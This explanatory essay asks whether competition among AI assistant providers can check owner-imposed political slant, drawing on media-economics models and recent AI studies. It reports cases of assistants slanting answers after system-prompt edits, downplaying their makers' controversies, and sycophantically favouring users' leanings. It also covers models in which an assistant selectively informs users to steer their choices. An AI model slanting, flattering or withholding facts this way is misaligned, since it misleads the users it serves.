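# Can competition among AI providers keep owners from slanting their assistants?

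## What owner-imposed slant is and how competition might check it

An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent that answers a user's questions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok. An assistant's provider is the company that trains and runs the model behind it. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall (2025) estimated from a survey that one in five Americans were already asking ChatGPT about politics.

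An owner who wants to tilt an assistant's answers towards a party, a country or the owner's own business has a large audience. The standard reply to this worry, taken from the economics of newspapers and television, is that users who dislike a tilted source can go to a rival, and an owner who expects this will hold back. Economists describe this as competition disciplining the owner. Whether it works for assistants depends on the kind of tilt, where it came from and what users do about it.

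### What counts as slant

Slant is a systematic tilt in what a source selects, stresses or omits, and it does not require false statements. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) gives an invented example in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces that unemployment has risen from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow". It gives the new rate, adds that 200,000 more people are out of work, quotes an economist who blames the administration and prints a photograph of a long line for unemployment benefits. Another paper runs "Turnaround in Sight", describes a rise of just 0.2 percent and quotes a stock-market strategist who finds the figures encouraging. Neither story contains anything false, but readers of the first never learn the old rate, so they cannot see how small the change was, and readers of the second never learn how high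 unemployment is.

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (2014), a survey by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, separates distortion from filtering. Distortion means misreporting a fact or hiding one the outlet could have passed on. Filtering means reducing many facts to a few, which every reporter has to do. A truthful report serves every reader at least as well as a distorted one, but no single selection of facts is best for everybody, because people face different decisions. An assistant that answers a question about an election in three paragraphs leaves out nearly everything, and often there is no neutral selection to measure the answer against. So it is usually safer to say that one assistant leans to the right of another than to say that either is free of slant.

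### Where slant comes from

Owner-imposed slant exists because the owner wants it, even at some cost in profit. The yardstick is profit-maximising slant, the amount a firm would choose if it cared about nothing but profit, which may be zero. Gentzkow and colleagues write the owner's payoff as a sum:

payoff = α × (share of people who act as the owner wishes) + ρ × (share of people who use the outlet)

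Here α is the weight the owner puts on influence, and ρ is the advertising revenue each user brings in. If a monopolist slants at all, it slants more as α grows and less as ρ grows. Even a monopolist with no interest in revenue stops short of total slant, because people would learn nothing from a totally slanted outlet, stop using it and escape its influence.

Demand-driven slant does not require α. The firm slants its reports because its audience likes them that way, so even a purely commercial owner would do it.

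In practice, slant that an owner imposes can be hard to tell apart from slant that serves profit. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who owns xAI, promised to "fix that by morning", and according to WUSF (2025) the answer then changed to "low fertility rates", which matches Musk's own position. This looks like an owner imposing his view, but the same edit would also raise profit if such answers keep subscribers happy on X, Musk's social network. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* described the slant of the public Grok as editorial choices for a specific audience on X. To tell which kind of slant this was, one would have to know whether an owner indifferent to the politics would have made the same edit.

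Economists class owner-imposed slant as supply-side slant, which also includes slant that begins with staff. *Persistent Media Bias* (Baron, 2004) models journalists whose career interests lead them to slant stories. In the model, the slant survives even when employers maximise profit and compete with each other, partly because journalists may accept lower pay in return for the freedom to slant. Something similar could hold for the engineers and policy staff of an AI company, but that is an extrapolation from newsrooms.

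An assistant can also have a slant that nobody chose. A language model first learns from a huge body of text (pre-training), and the provider then turns it into a usable assistant (post-training), partly by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it towards those they prefer. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a skew towards left-leaning content in every dataset it examined from open-source models. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models, in most cases before post-training had begun. Slant can also come from the ratings, because raters may have biases of their own and training can overlook the preferences of a minority among them (*Ask ChatGPT*, 2025).

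Post-training appears to matter more for national bias than for left–right bias. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after post-training by asking them which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Most were close to neutral beforehand, and post-training moved six of the seven in the direction associated with the maker's country or region. Seven small models are a thin sample, and a simple count of six out of seven is not statistically significant. The direction of a shift is also little evidence of motive, since a company could have told its raters what to prefer or merely hired them locally.

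Finke and Casper (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Corporate Loyalty*. They found that models from four of seven companies played down their own maker's controversies, but their experiment could not show whether the companies intended this, whether it was a by-product of other choices, such as training on text by their own employees, or whether the models developed the tendency during training without anyone steering them toward it.

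Competition affects slant differently depending on its origin. An owner who imposes slant gives up profit, and a rival can attract the users who leave. Demand-driven slant earns profit, so a rival has reason to copy it or offer the opposite slant. No one defends unchosen slant, but providers that train on similar text may all share it, in which case dissatisfied users have no better option.

### Where an owner can act on an assistant

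A newspaper owner works through editors. The owner of an assistant has at least five points of control:

- The provider picks the training data, and can add, drop or repeat material that favours one side.
- The provider sets the instructions for rating answers during training, and so influences which viewpoints and which tone score well.
- The provider can write rules for the model's behaviour, as OpenAI did in its Model Spec, where the company rules out "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda.
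- The provider writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that it adds to every conversation, and in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, xAI used Grok's to have it assume that some media information is biased.
- The provider decides which sources the assistant can search, sometimes with unexpected results: Hall and Miyazaki, whose work on Japan Stanford FSI summarised, found that adding a search of X amplified left-leaning recommendations there.

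These methods differ in speed and precision. Editing a system prompt is quick and cheap because it requires no retraining, but it is imprecise. The Decoder reported that when the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive prompts, xAI's edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right by July 11, 2025, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. One of the edits instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect". Grok later praised Hitler, and xAI temporarily withdrew the instruction.

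Slant can also enter different assistants at different points. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a test in which the research team Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University pressed one OpenAI model and one Grok model to pick candidates in American elections. With web search switched off, the OpenAI model still picked someone in 25 of 30 races, while Grok declined in 27. Parikh concluded that the OpenAI model's choice comes largely from its weights, the numbers set during training, and that Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger run, in which Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 of 479 races and the OpenAI model did so in 43. In that run, the team had also supplied the candidates' names and parties, so search was not the only thing that changed.

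Outsiders see little of this. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the published history was missing a line xAI had blamed for antisemitic output. Convovo's team counted about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) in a request to Grok. The team could neither read nor remove these tokens, which may have contained instructions.

An assistant can also tilt towards its owner's views without a visible instruction. Grok 4 at one point searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested topics such as immigration, although The Decoder noted that its official system prompt contained no instruction to do so.

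### What has to happen for users to discipline an owner

In the simplest model of Gentzkow and colleagues, a second firm is enough to eliminate owner-imposed slant, even if both owners have the same politics. All users choose the outlet that slants less. If one owner slants, the other can slant very slightly less, win the entire audience and give up almost no influence over each person in it. This incentive exists at any level of slant above zero, so neither owner slants in the end.

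The result is striking, but it rests on users who know each outlet's slant before choosing, who all want unslanted reports and who can move to a rival at no cost. Without those assumptions, discipline depends on a chain of conditions:

1. Users notice the slant. Someone who reads only one of the unemployment stories cannot see the missing figure, and an assistant delivers its answers in private. Finke and Casper needed 206 news stories and 21 models to establish a tendency that, they argue, ordinary use would not reveal.
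2. Users dislike it. Those who share the owner's views, or mistake the tilt for accuracy, have no reason to go.
3. A less slanted rival exists, and is good enough at everything else. Two firms may be too few. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Brocas and colleagues in which a firm can also drown out its rival's news, and there slant disappears only with four firms, two on each side.
4. Users are able to leave. Some cannot, because an employer or a device maker has chosen the assistant for them, or because leaving means losing stored data.
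5. Enough of them actually leave, or the owner believes that they would.
6. The loss outweighs what the owner gains from slanting. Say an assistant has 10 million users worth $20 a year each, and slant drives away 5 percent of them. The owner loses $10 million a year, and will keep slanting if the influence is worth more than that. For scale, Begeek put Musk's support for Republican candidates at more than $445 million.

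If any one link breaks, the owner is protected, though a link can hold for some topics and fail for others. People choose an assistant for coding, homework and travel plans as well as for politics. An owner who slants only the few answers that touch on a favoured cause therefore risks only a small part of the product's value, and even less if those answers are hard to check. Journalists, researchers and rival firms can help users notice slant by comparing assistants and publishing what they find.

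### What competition could change

People who agree that competition works against slant may have different results in mind. Each assistant might become less slanted, the range of views on offer might widen while every assistant stays as slanted as before, or an owner who slants an assistant might reach fewer people.

Shleifer (2015), in *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, draws part of this distinction when he asks whether competition makes individual outlets more accurate, so that a person with one source is better informed, or only lets the "whole truth" emerge for a hypothetical reader who samples many. The Crédit Mobilier affair, a nineteenth-century bribery scandal that involved mainly Republican congressmen, shows both results. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, recount that Republican newspapers at first called the accusation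 a lie, while Democratic and independent papers printed more of the key facts. At that stage, a reader who bought papers from both sides could piece the story together, but one who read only a Republican paper probably could not. The Republican papers later reported just as many of the facts as the Democratic ones, presumably because their editors feared for their credibility, and then even their most loyal readers learned what had happened.

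*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defends competition among AI models mainly because it can bring a wider range of views into public discussion, but concedes that promoting competition does not achieve the same thing as removing bias from a model. A wider range helps people who cross-check by consulting sources with opposite slants, so that each supplies what the other omits, but it does little for someone who uses only one assistant.

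A slanted assistant influences fewer people when users leave. If slanted answers change the minds of one user in ten, an assistant with 10 million users changes a million minds. If 3 million users leave, that number falls to 700,000, but the 7 million who stay get the same answers as before. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the people who leave are unlikely to be typical. If they are mainly people who disagreed with the owner, the assistant loses the users the owner most wanted to persuade and keeps those who already agreed.

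### Two opposing expectations

Some expect rivals to expose slant and users to punish it. People can compare a report with what competitors say, and a firm that competes head to head gains directly from damaging the other's reputation. News organisations have suffered badly when others exposed their failings. After Jayson Blair's fraudulent reporting for the New York Times came to light, two of the paper's top editors resigned. On this view, having more rivals makes exposure both more likely and more damaging.

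Rivals might instead cater to separate camps. In a model by Mullainathan and Shleifer, readers like to see their beliefs confirmed, and two competing newspapers slant in opposite directions. Users then choose the source that agrees with their political views. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare the result to a trial in which half the jury hears only the prosecution and the other half only the defence. In separate work on online news, they describe how the internet could reduce this sorting by giving people cheap access to a very wide range of sources, or increase it by making outlets for very narrow tastes cheap to run.

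How well competition checks slant depends largely on why people prefer sources that agree with them. Some think those sources are more accurate, and a rival who proves otherwise can win them over. Others want the agreement itself and won't mind learning that their source left something out. Gentzkow and Shapiro expected competition to deter outright falsehood and the omission of major facts. They were much less sure it would deter subtle spin, which is harder to expose and is the only kind of slant in the two unemployment stories.

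## How rival news outlets behave when readers want confirmation

A second outlet ends an owner's slant if every reader wants a straight report and can tell which outlet provides one. Mullainathan and Shleifer modeled competition between newspapers whose readers would rather have their beliefs confirmed. The owners in their model care only about profit, so all the slant comes from reader demand.

### What readers want and what outlets choose

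Suppose the news concerns a single quantity, such as the state of the economy, with positive numbers for good news and negative numbers for bad. An outlet receives data d and publishes n = d + s, where s is the slant. A reader who believes the figure is b, and who pays a price P for the paper, gets

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of having the news. The second term is the time and effort it takes to work out what a slanted outlet left out, and the third is the discomfort of reading something far from what one believes. The weights χ and φ set how much each of these matters, and a reader who wants only accuracy has a φ of zero. Someone who buys no paper has a utility of zero.

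Each outlet first announces a rule for turning data into reports, then sets a price after seeing the other's rule. Readers decide what to buy based on their average experience of each rule. Both outlets then receive the same data and report them as their rules require. The model therefore describes an outlet's settled leaning and has little bearing on the decision to spin a particular story.

To please a reader with belief b, an outlet minimises the two costs together, which gives a slant of

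s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

With equal weights, the report is halfway between the data and the belief. An outlet with many readers uses the same formula but must replace b with a single target, B. The rest of the model is about which target it chooses.

### Three kinds of audience

In the table, both weights equal 1 and the observed data equal 0.2. The price calculations also use a ū of 6.5 and a data distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

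| Readers | One outlet reports | Its price | Two rivals report | Their price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want only accuracy | 0.2 | 6.5 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
| All believe 1 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.85 and −0.65 | 3 |

When readers want accuracy, even a monopolist provides it, because it gains nothing by annoying them with slanted news. A second outlet lowers the price of the paper but doesn't make the reporting more accurate.

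Readers who share a bias get the same slant from any number of competing outlets as from a single one. A rival that printed the unslanted 0.2 would lose these readers, because they prefer 0.6. Mullainathan and Shleifer expected this on subjects such as foreign countries and crime, where most of a paper's readers may hold similar views. Competition does discipline owners here, since anyone who strays from 0.6 in either direction loses the whole audience, but it holds them to the readers' bias even when they want to tell the truth.

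The paper became well known for its analysis of divided readers. A monopolist aims for the middle of the audience, so its target is 0 and it reports 0.1. This report is still slanted, because readers who expect little to have happened also prefer not to be surprised. Two rivals aim at −1.5 and 1.5, which are 1.5 times as far from the middle as the most extreme readers.

A newspaper aims beyond all its readers because outlets that resemble each other have to compete on price, while outlets far apart can each charge more. Suppose two outlets start with targets of −1.5 and 1.5. If the left-hand outlet moves its target in to −1, its share of readers rises from 50 to 54 percent, but its price falls from 3 to 2.71, and its revenue per reader in the market drops from 1.50 to 1.47. If it moves out to −2 instead, it can charge 3.21, but its share falls to 46 percent and its revenue again drops to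 1.47.

Mullainathan has compared rival news outlets to ice-cream sellers on a beach. A lone seller sets up in the middle. Two sellers in the middle could compete only on price, so they move to opposite ends, where each can charge more to swimmers who don't want a long walk.

Rivalry causes the extra distance. A single owner with two papers would also give them different slants to suit different tastes, but neither slant would be more extreme than the views of the most extreme readers. Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that a proposal to bring more Western news to Arab audiences would mostly attract people who already sympathised with the Western outlets, and that al-Jazeera might respond by moving its slant further from theirs.

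The figure of 3/2 is less robust than the tendency behind it, because it depends on beliefs being evenly spread and discomfort growing with the square of distance. If discomfort grew in proportion to distance, the model would have no equilibrium. If beliefs lie very far apart, people in the middle will stop reading unless the outlets move their targets back toward the center, possibly to within the range of their readers' beliefs.

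### What a reader gains from taking both papers

A reader of both rivals in the example sees 0.85 and −0.65, which average to 0.1, no better than the monopolist's report. Averaging cancels out the two targets, but the data still has only half weight, as it did in each outlet's report.

Cross-checking does better because Mullainathan and Shleifer treat the data as a string of favourable and unfavourable facts, and an outlet slants by dropping some of one kind. Take 100 facts, 60 of them favourable, and score a report by subtracting the number of unfavourable facts from the number of favourable ones and dividing by the total reported. The full list scores 0.2. The upbeat outlet prints all 60 favourable facts and about 5 of the others, which scores roughly 0.85. The gloomy one prints all 40 unfavourable facts and 8 or 9 of the others, which scores roughly −0.65. A reader who combines the two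 lists, instead of averaging the two impressions, has all 100 facts and gets the correct score of 0.2.

Their example is the coverage of Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. The left-wing press looked for information that excused the president, while the right-wing press looked for information that incriminated him. A patient reader of both could learn most of what had happened.

Cross-checking outlets works only if they lean in opposite directions. When both lean the same way, the less slanted one already prints everything the other does, so reading the more slanted one adds nothing. Cross-checking therefore fails on subjects where readers share a bias. Mullainathan's example was the period after September 11, when hardly anyone in America was asking whether US actions had led to the attacks, and someone who followed both liberal and conservative media could still have missed facts.

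This model treats readers who take both papers as hypothetical, too rare to affect what the outlets do. Xiang and Sarvary (2007), in *News Consumption and Media Bias*, made such readers a real part of the market and found that slant increased, although they had expected these readers to restrain it. In their model the truth lies somewhere between 0 and 1, some readers want confirmation, and others want only the truth and will buy both papers to get it. If the confirmation-seekers' beliefs run from 0.4 to 0.6 and nobody else is buying, the outlets adopt stances of 0.35 and 0.65. When there is one truth-seeker for every two confirmation-seekers, the stances move out to 0.2 and 0.8.

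Truth-seekers reliably buy both papers, so neither outlet has to compete for them, and both want to charge them more. A price war over the confirmation-seekers would make that harder, so the outlets avoid one by moving their slants further apart.

Yet the truth-seekers end up better informed, because an outlet can omit facts but cannot invent them. Suppose the truth is 0.7 and an outlet known for a stance of 0.2 reports 0.4 because it has no more unfavourable facts to print. A reader who knows the stance can see that the report fell short of it and infer that the truth is 0.7. The more extreme the stances, the more often one of the outlets falls short in this way. In the example, the expected squared error of someone who reads both outlets falls by about four-fifths when the stances become more extreme, though that reader also pays more.

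Both outlets slant only if the truth-seekers care a great deal about accuracy and either facts are cheap to collect or truth-seekers are numerous. If facts are expensive to collect and truth-seekers are few, one outlet reports honestly and the truth-seekers read only that one. As evidence, Xiang and Sarvary cited American surveys from 2000 to 2004, in which more people came to follow both CNN and Fox News while each network's loyal audience grew more extreme, but two trends over four years could have many other causes.

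Xiang and Sarvary state a limit that is more important for owner-imposed slant. Readers can work back to the truth only when they know each outlet's stance. When stances are unclear, or the bias comes from political ownership, more bias means less information. An assistant with an undeclared tilt on a few topics fits that description better than a newspaper with a familiar leaning does.

### Slant that goes beyond omission

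Cross-checking depends on outlets omitting facts but not inventing them. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that outlets don't invent evidence. If they did, the pooled list would include both sides' inventions. Mullainathan and Shleifer also assume that both outlets start with the same facts and use similar rules to decide which to omit. If the rival paper only sometimes reports what the first one omits, reading both still helps, but less.

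Much of the slant in an assistant's answers is likely to come from leaving facts out. But assistants also make mistakes, so a user who combines two answers gets the errors as well as the facts.

Unlike newspaper readers, users who suspect an omission can ask the assistant for the other side, which seems to favour them. If the assistant answers honestly, slant becomes easier to undo, which in the model means a lower χ. But readers who can easily undo slant also tolerate more of it. If χ falls from φ to half of φ, the outlet goes two-thirds of the way to the reader's belief instead of half. Users who ask the follow-up question gain, but the rest are left with a more slanted answer than before.

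### What changes when the assistant is free

Providers benefit from setting their targets apart because the distance lets them charge higher prices. If the price is fixed at zero, that benefit disappears. Every user in the example then picks the assistant with the nearer target, so each provider gains users by moving its target towards the other's. Both targets end up in the middle, where both assistants report 0.1.

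Gentzkow and colleagues describe a result by Chan and Suen in which two outlets that do not compete on price take the same position. Advertising can have a similar effect. Jaskold Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac (2001) argue in *Press advertising and the ascent of the ‘Pensée Unique’* that reliance on advertising income leads editors, in several cases, to moderate the political message they would otherwise give readers.

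Free news outlets do not always converge, however. In the model that Gentzkow and colleagues built for their survey, outlets earn their money from advertising and readers give up only their time. Two outlets can still split, one for each political camp, because some people would rather skip the news than read a version that doesn't suit them, and an outlet that leans their way can attract them. Whether free assistants converge therefore depends on what dissatisfied users would do. Few people are likely to give up AI altogether over its politics when they use it for so much else, so convergence is more plausible for assistants than for political news.

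A product can also be only partly free. Xiang and Sarvary count a reader's willingness to sit through advertisements as a kind of price, and usage limits on an assistant could work similarly. Where providers compete on such terms, or on subscriptions, they regain some of the incentive to differ from their rivals in slant.

### An owner with politics in a divided market

The owners in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model want only money, but the model can also be used to estimate roughly how much revenue an owner would lose by pursuing political goals. Suppose the owner of the right-hand paper wants to aim at 2 instead of 1.5, which changes the report in the example from 0.85 to 1.1. By the arithmetic already given for the left-hand paper, the owner loses about 2 percent of revenue if the rival doesn't change its slant. The loss is small because the paper's readers already wanted a rightward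 slant, and the extra distance from the rival lets the paper charge them more. Competition therefore hardly constrains an owner whose politics match one camp of a divided audience.

In the free version, the same half-point move loses a provider a quarter of its audience. Both providers start in the middle with half the users each. If one moves its target from 0 to 0.5, it keeps only the users with beliefs above 0.25, who make up 37.5 percent of the total. The rival can then take more users by following it.

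This stylised calculation ignores every reason for choosing an assistant except politics. Still, it suggests that an owner's freedom to slant an assistant depends on how the product earns money. An owner who sells subscriptions to a loyal camp can slant it much more than one who needs the largest free audience. American newspapers provide real evidence on how closely slant follows readers' politics and what an outlet loses by departing from it.

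Assistants might also diverge politically without any owner intending it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes a loop in which people choose assistants partly by political identity, and each provider then refines its model on feedback from its own users. According to the paper, however, these differences may disappear in training.

### A different answer for each user

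An assistant that can infer a user's politics from earlier conversations can target each user separately, whereas a newspaper has to pick one target for all its readers. Mullainathan and Shleifer did not consider this case, but their second result can be applied to one user at a time, because a single user is in effect an audience that shares one belief.

With the data at 0.2, an assistant that tailored its answers would tell a user who believes 1 that the figure is 0.6, and a user who believes −1 that it is −0.4. Every rival would do the same, because any other answer would please that user less. Each user gets less slant than with two rival newspapers, where the first would have read 0.85 and the second −0.65. But users lose the protection of having outlets on opposite sides, because a second assistant would also tell the first user 0.6 and omit the same facts. To find those facts, the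 user would have to hide their politics or look at answers given to somebody else.

Tailoring would also help an owner with an agenda, who could slant answers most for the users least likely to leave and give everyone else unslanted ones. An average over all users would then understate the slant that some of them receive.

Some evidence suggests that assistants' answers vary with the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants (2026)* concludes that an assistant's political behaviour varies across users, kinds of topic and releases. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people state which way they were leaning on various decisions before chatting with an AI. The AI then gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Participants did not prefer a version that agreed with them even more, so φ may be too small among assistant users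 to produce heavy slant in this model.

### Readers who want the truth but cannot tell who has it

People may also choose sources that agree with them because they take agreement as a sign of quality. Someone who is fairly sure that a policy worked will tend to think an outlet reporting that it failed is badly informed. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that this alone can lead outlets to slant their reports, even if readers want only the truth.

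Gentzkow and colleagues give a compact version in which some outlets always know the truth and report it. Ordinary outlets have imperfect evidence and want readers to think they are well informed. Suppose a reader is 70 percent sure the policy worked, half of all outlets are well informed, and the rest have evidence that is right 80 percent of the time.

If ordinary outlets were honest, the reader would expect them to report success 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for well-informed outlets. A report of success would then raise the reader's estimate that the outlet is well informed from 50 to 53 percent, and a report of failure would lower it to 44 percent. An ordinary outlet with evidence of failure therefore has an incentive to report success anyway. In equilibrium, it does so 21 percent of the time. At that rate, ordinary outlets report success as often as well-informed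 ones, so reporting success no longer improves an outlet's reputation and the incentive disappears.

Outlets slant their reports more when readers are more certain. If the reader is 90 percent sure, the outlet suppresses evidence of failure 62 percent of the time. Better evidence reduces the slant. If the reader is 70 percent sure and the evidence is right 95 percent of the time, the outlet suppresses evidence of failure 6 percent of the time. Neither readers nor outlets want this slant, which always makes readers worse off and can reduce outlets' profits, because people value a paper less when they can't rely on it.

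The more likely readers are to learn what really happened, the less an outlet gains by telling them what they expect, and if they are certain to learn it, the slant disappears. This may be why reports of weather, sport and election results show so little slant, while coverage of the effects of government spending shows more. Competition reduces slant in this model because readers can check one outlet's report against another's. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, where readers want the confirmation itself, competition leaves slant unchanged or makes it worse.

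A newer paper, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), applies similar reasoning to AI. It models a person who has to choose between two answers to the same question, as human raters do when providers train chatbots. One answer comes from a system that has the correct answer and the other from one that is guessing, and the only goal of each system is to be chosen. The person knows a little about the subject, enough to rule out some answers. For example, someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a false expert on Roman history who uses one.

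In the best equilibrium for the judge, the informed system tells the truth. When both answers look possible, the judge favours the more extreme one. This removes the advantage of moderate answers, which would otherwise be a guesser's safest choice. If the judge tossed a coin instead, the incentive to pander would return. Even in the best equilibrium, a guesser may lean towards what the judge already finds plausible, depending on what the judge knows and how the true answers are distributed.

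Wanting to be chosen over a rival can be enough to keep an informed source honest. But Hörner and Onuchic assume that neither source has an agenda and that the judge wants to pick the expert. Their model doesn't cover an owner who knows the truth but prefers a different answer. Judges who start with better information are also more likely to end up certain of the truth, so the same pair of sources can widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed users.

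Real people probably mix the desire for accuracy with the desire for confirmation without knowing it. Mullainathan remarked that accuracy as the customer judges it is what matters in the market, and that CBS viewers found CBS accurate and Fox biased, while Fox viewers thought the reverse. In a model by Daniel Stone that Gentzkow and colleagues describe, people wrongly believe themselves unbiased and conclude that reporters who share their views must be unbiased too. They therefore choose slanted news when they are looking for accurate news, and more competition can make their news less informative.

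### Checkable questions and questions of value

The two accounts apply to different kinds of questions. If a user asks whether unemployment rose last month, an official figure will settle it, and an assistant's wrong answer can be exposed within minutes. People may dispute for years whether a spending programme created jobs, so an outlet that tells readers what they expect runs little risk. No later evidence can settle whether the jobs were worth the higher taxes.

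On that last kind of question, preferring a like-minded source can be rational. Gentzkow and colleagues compare relying on a short recommendation to delegating a decision. Two voters might agree on all the facts but differ in how strong the case for a tax cut must be to win their vote. Each does best with an adviser who shares their standard, just as a cautious investor does best with a cautious broker. Such readers gain nothing from falsehoods, so outlets that cater to them differ only in what they select and how they summarize it.

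Whether this sorting harms readers depends on what divides them. In the survey's model, readers with different values are better off with two outlets than with one, because each camp gets advice suited to its own aims. If the camps instead disagree about the facts, some readers are mistaken, and an outlet that caters to them helps them stay mistaken. Competition may then leave readers worse off on average, although it can still do some good by drawing in people who would otherwise follow no news.

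Most political questions involve both facts and value judgments. A user who asks an assistant whether to support a higher minimum wage needs evidence about jobs and wages, and a way to weigh gains for one group against losses for another. An owner can keep the evidence accurate and still slant how the assistant weighs those gains and losses. A rival can offer an assistant that weighs them differently, but it cannot publish a fact that shows the first assistant is wrong.

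## When competing providers with different aims end up serving the user

Unlike the newspaper owners in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, who wanted only money, the AI providers in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) want only to influence what the user finally does, such as which drug a doctor prescribes or how a citizen votes. They earn nothing from being consulted. Every provider's aims may conflict with the user's, but Collina and colleagues prove that competition can still leave her about as well off as a single provider that wanted exactly what she wants would, as long as the providers' aims differ in the right way.

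### What a single provider would tell her

The theory builds on Bayesian persuasion, a model Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In it, an informed sender commits to a rule for what to say in each situation. A receiver who knows the rule draws the correct conclusion from whatever she hears, then acts. The sender can't trick her, but can choose how much she learns.

A user with only one AI to consult may learn nothing useful from it. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) consider an AI that knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The user's goal is to get as many right as possible, and the AI's goal is for her to answer yes as often as possible. Suppose there are 100 unrelated questions, each with a 30 percent chance that the answer is yes. On her own, the user would answer no every time and get about 70 right. The AI recommends yes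 for the 30 questions where that is correct and for 30 of the other 70. Its yes recommendations are then right half the time, so she has no reason to reject them. She still gets about 70 right, but she now answers yes 60 times instead of never. If the answers are related, she can gain something, though never more than half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one.

### The market alignment condition

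Collina and colleagues add rival senders and let the parties talk for several rounds. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule that fixes how its assistant replies at any point in any conversation, much as a company does when it releases a model. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the assistants. She then takes an action, a, and everyone's payoff depends on a and on the state of the world, y. The assistants have information about y that she lacks.

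Write u(a, y) for the user's payoff and Uᵢ(a, y) for the payoff of provider i. The market alignment condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In words, some weighted average of the providers' aims comes within ε of the user's aim. The constant doesn't change which action is best. Suitable weights must exist, but nobody has to know them or calculate the average.

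Collina and colleagues give the example of medical assistants that drug companies build or sponsor. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. Every prescription one company wins is lost to the others, so averaging the companies' aims cancels out the commercial interests and leaves the doctor's aim of helping patients recover. This works only if every company with a relevant drug is in the market. If one is missing, the rest share a bias against its drug.

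The condition could also hold if providers try to serve the user and their errors are random and independent, so that the errors average out. This may take many providers. With ten possible actions, ten states and an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the paper's formula requires 415 providers for the condition to be 95 percent likely. Fewer could be enough if they are weighted unequally. But errors that all providers share, for instance because they train on similar text, would not average out.

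### Three guarantees

In the table, U* is what the user would get from a single provider whose aims matched hers exactly. An equilibrium is a set of conversation rules that no provider would gain by changing on its own. All three guarantees also require the market alignment condition.

| How the user deals with the assistants | What else has to hold | What she gets in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
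| Questions all of them, then takes the best action | A fully aligned provider could lead her to the best possible action | At least U* − 2ε |
| Questions all of them, always states her honest estimates, and sometimes takes a slightly worse action | Her information and the assistants' information overlap instead of completing each other | Close to the best possible payoff, minus 2ε and some further errors |
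| Tests all of them, then uses only the best one | Nothing | At least U* − 2ε |

A user who consults every assistant is safe from slanted advice if it doesn't matter which one informs her. Once she knows the best action, she will take it, whichever provider led her to it. This condition holds, for example, if an assistant can pass on everything it knows.

Often an assistant can only give her a rough idea of how good each action is, so a tiny difference between two providers' answers might tip her from one action to another. The second guarantee therefore has her choose partly at random, giving each action a probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff). Small errors in what she learns then change her behaviour only slightly, and the randomness lowers her expected payoff by at most ln(number of actions)/λ. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) gives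 a related result, in which a receiver who commits to a suitable random policy can make truthfulness an equilibrium among senders who each observe only their own part of the facts.

This guarantee is of little use for conversations of ordinary length. For a choice between two actions, the proof requires about 600 trillion rounds to ensure that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth 99 percent of the time. That is a worst-case bound, and real conversations might settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

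The guarantee for a user who picks one assistant needs no such extras. It also comes closest to real life, where a person or employer might try several products and then subscribe to one.

### Why a rival would break the silence

Suppose a user, whom Collina and colleagues call Alice, has to vote yes or no on a tax cut. The cut has a 60 percent chance of being good for her, and both assistants available to her can correctly determine whether it is. She scores 1 for voting the right way and 0 otherwise. Each provider's owner gets Alice's score, plus 2 if she votes the way that owner prefers, which is yes for one and no for the other. Both owners would therefore rather have her vote their way than vote correctly.

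A bonus of 2 for a no vote is the same as a penalty of 2 for a yes vote, apart from a constant. So one aim is Alice's plus a bias, and the other is Alice's minus the same bias. When the two aims have equal weights, the biases cancel and ε is 0.

If neither assistant says anything useful, Alice votes yes and is right 60 percent of the time. The table compares this with what happens if either assistant starts telling her the truth.

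| Payoff to | Both assistants uninformative | One assistant truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 1 |
| Owner who wants a yes | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Owner who wants a no | 0.6 | 1.8 |

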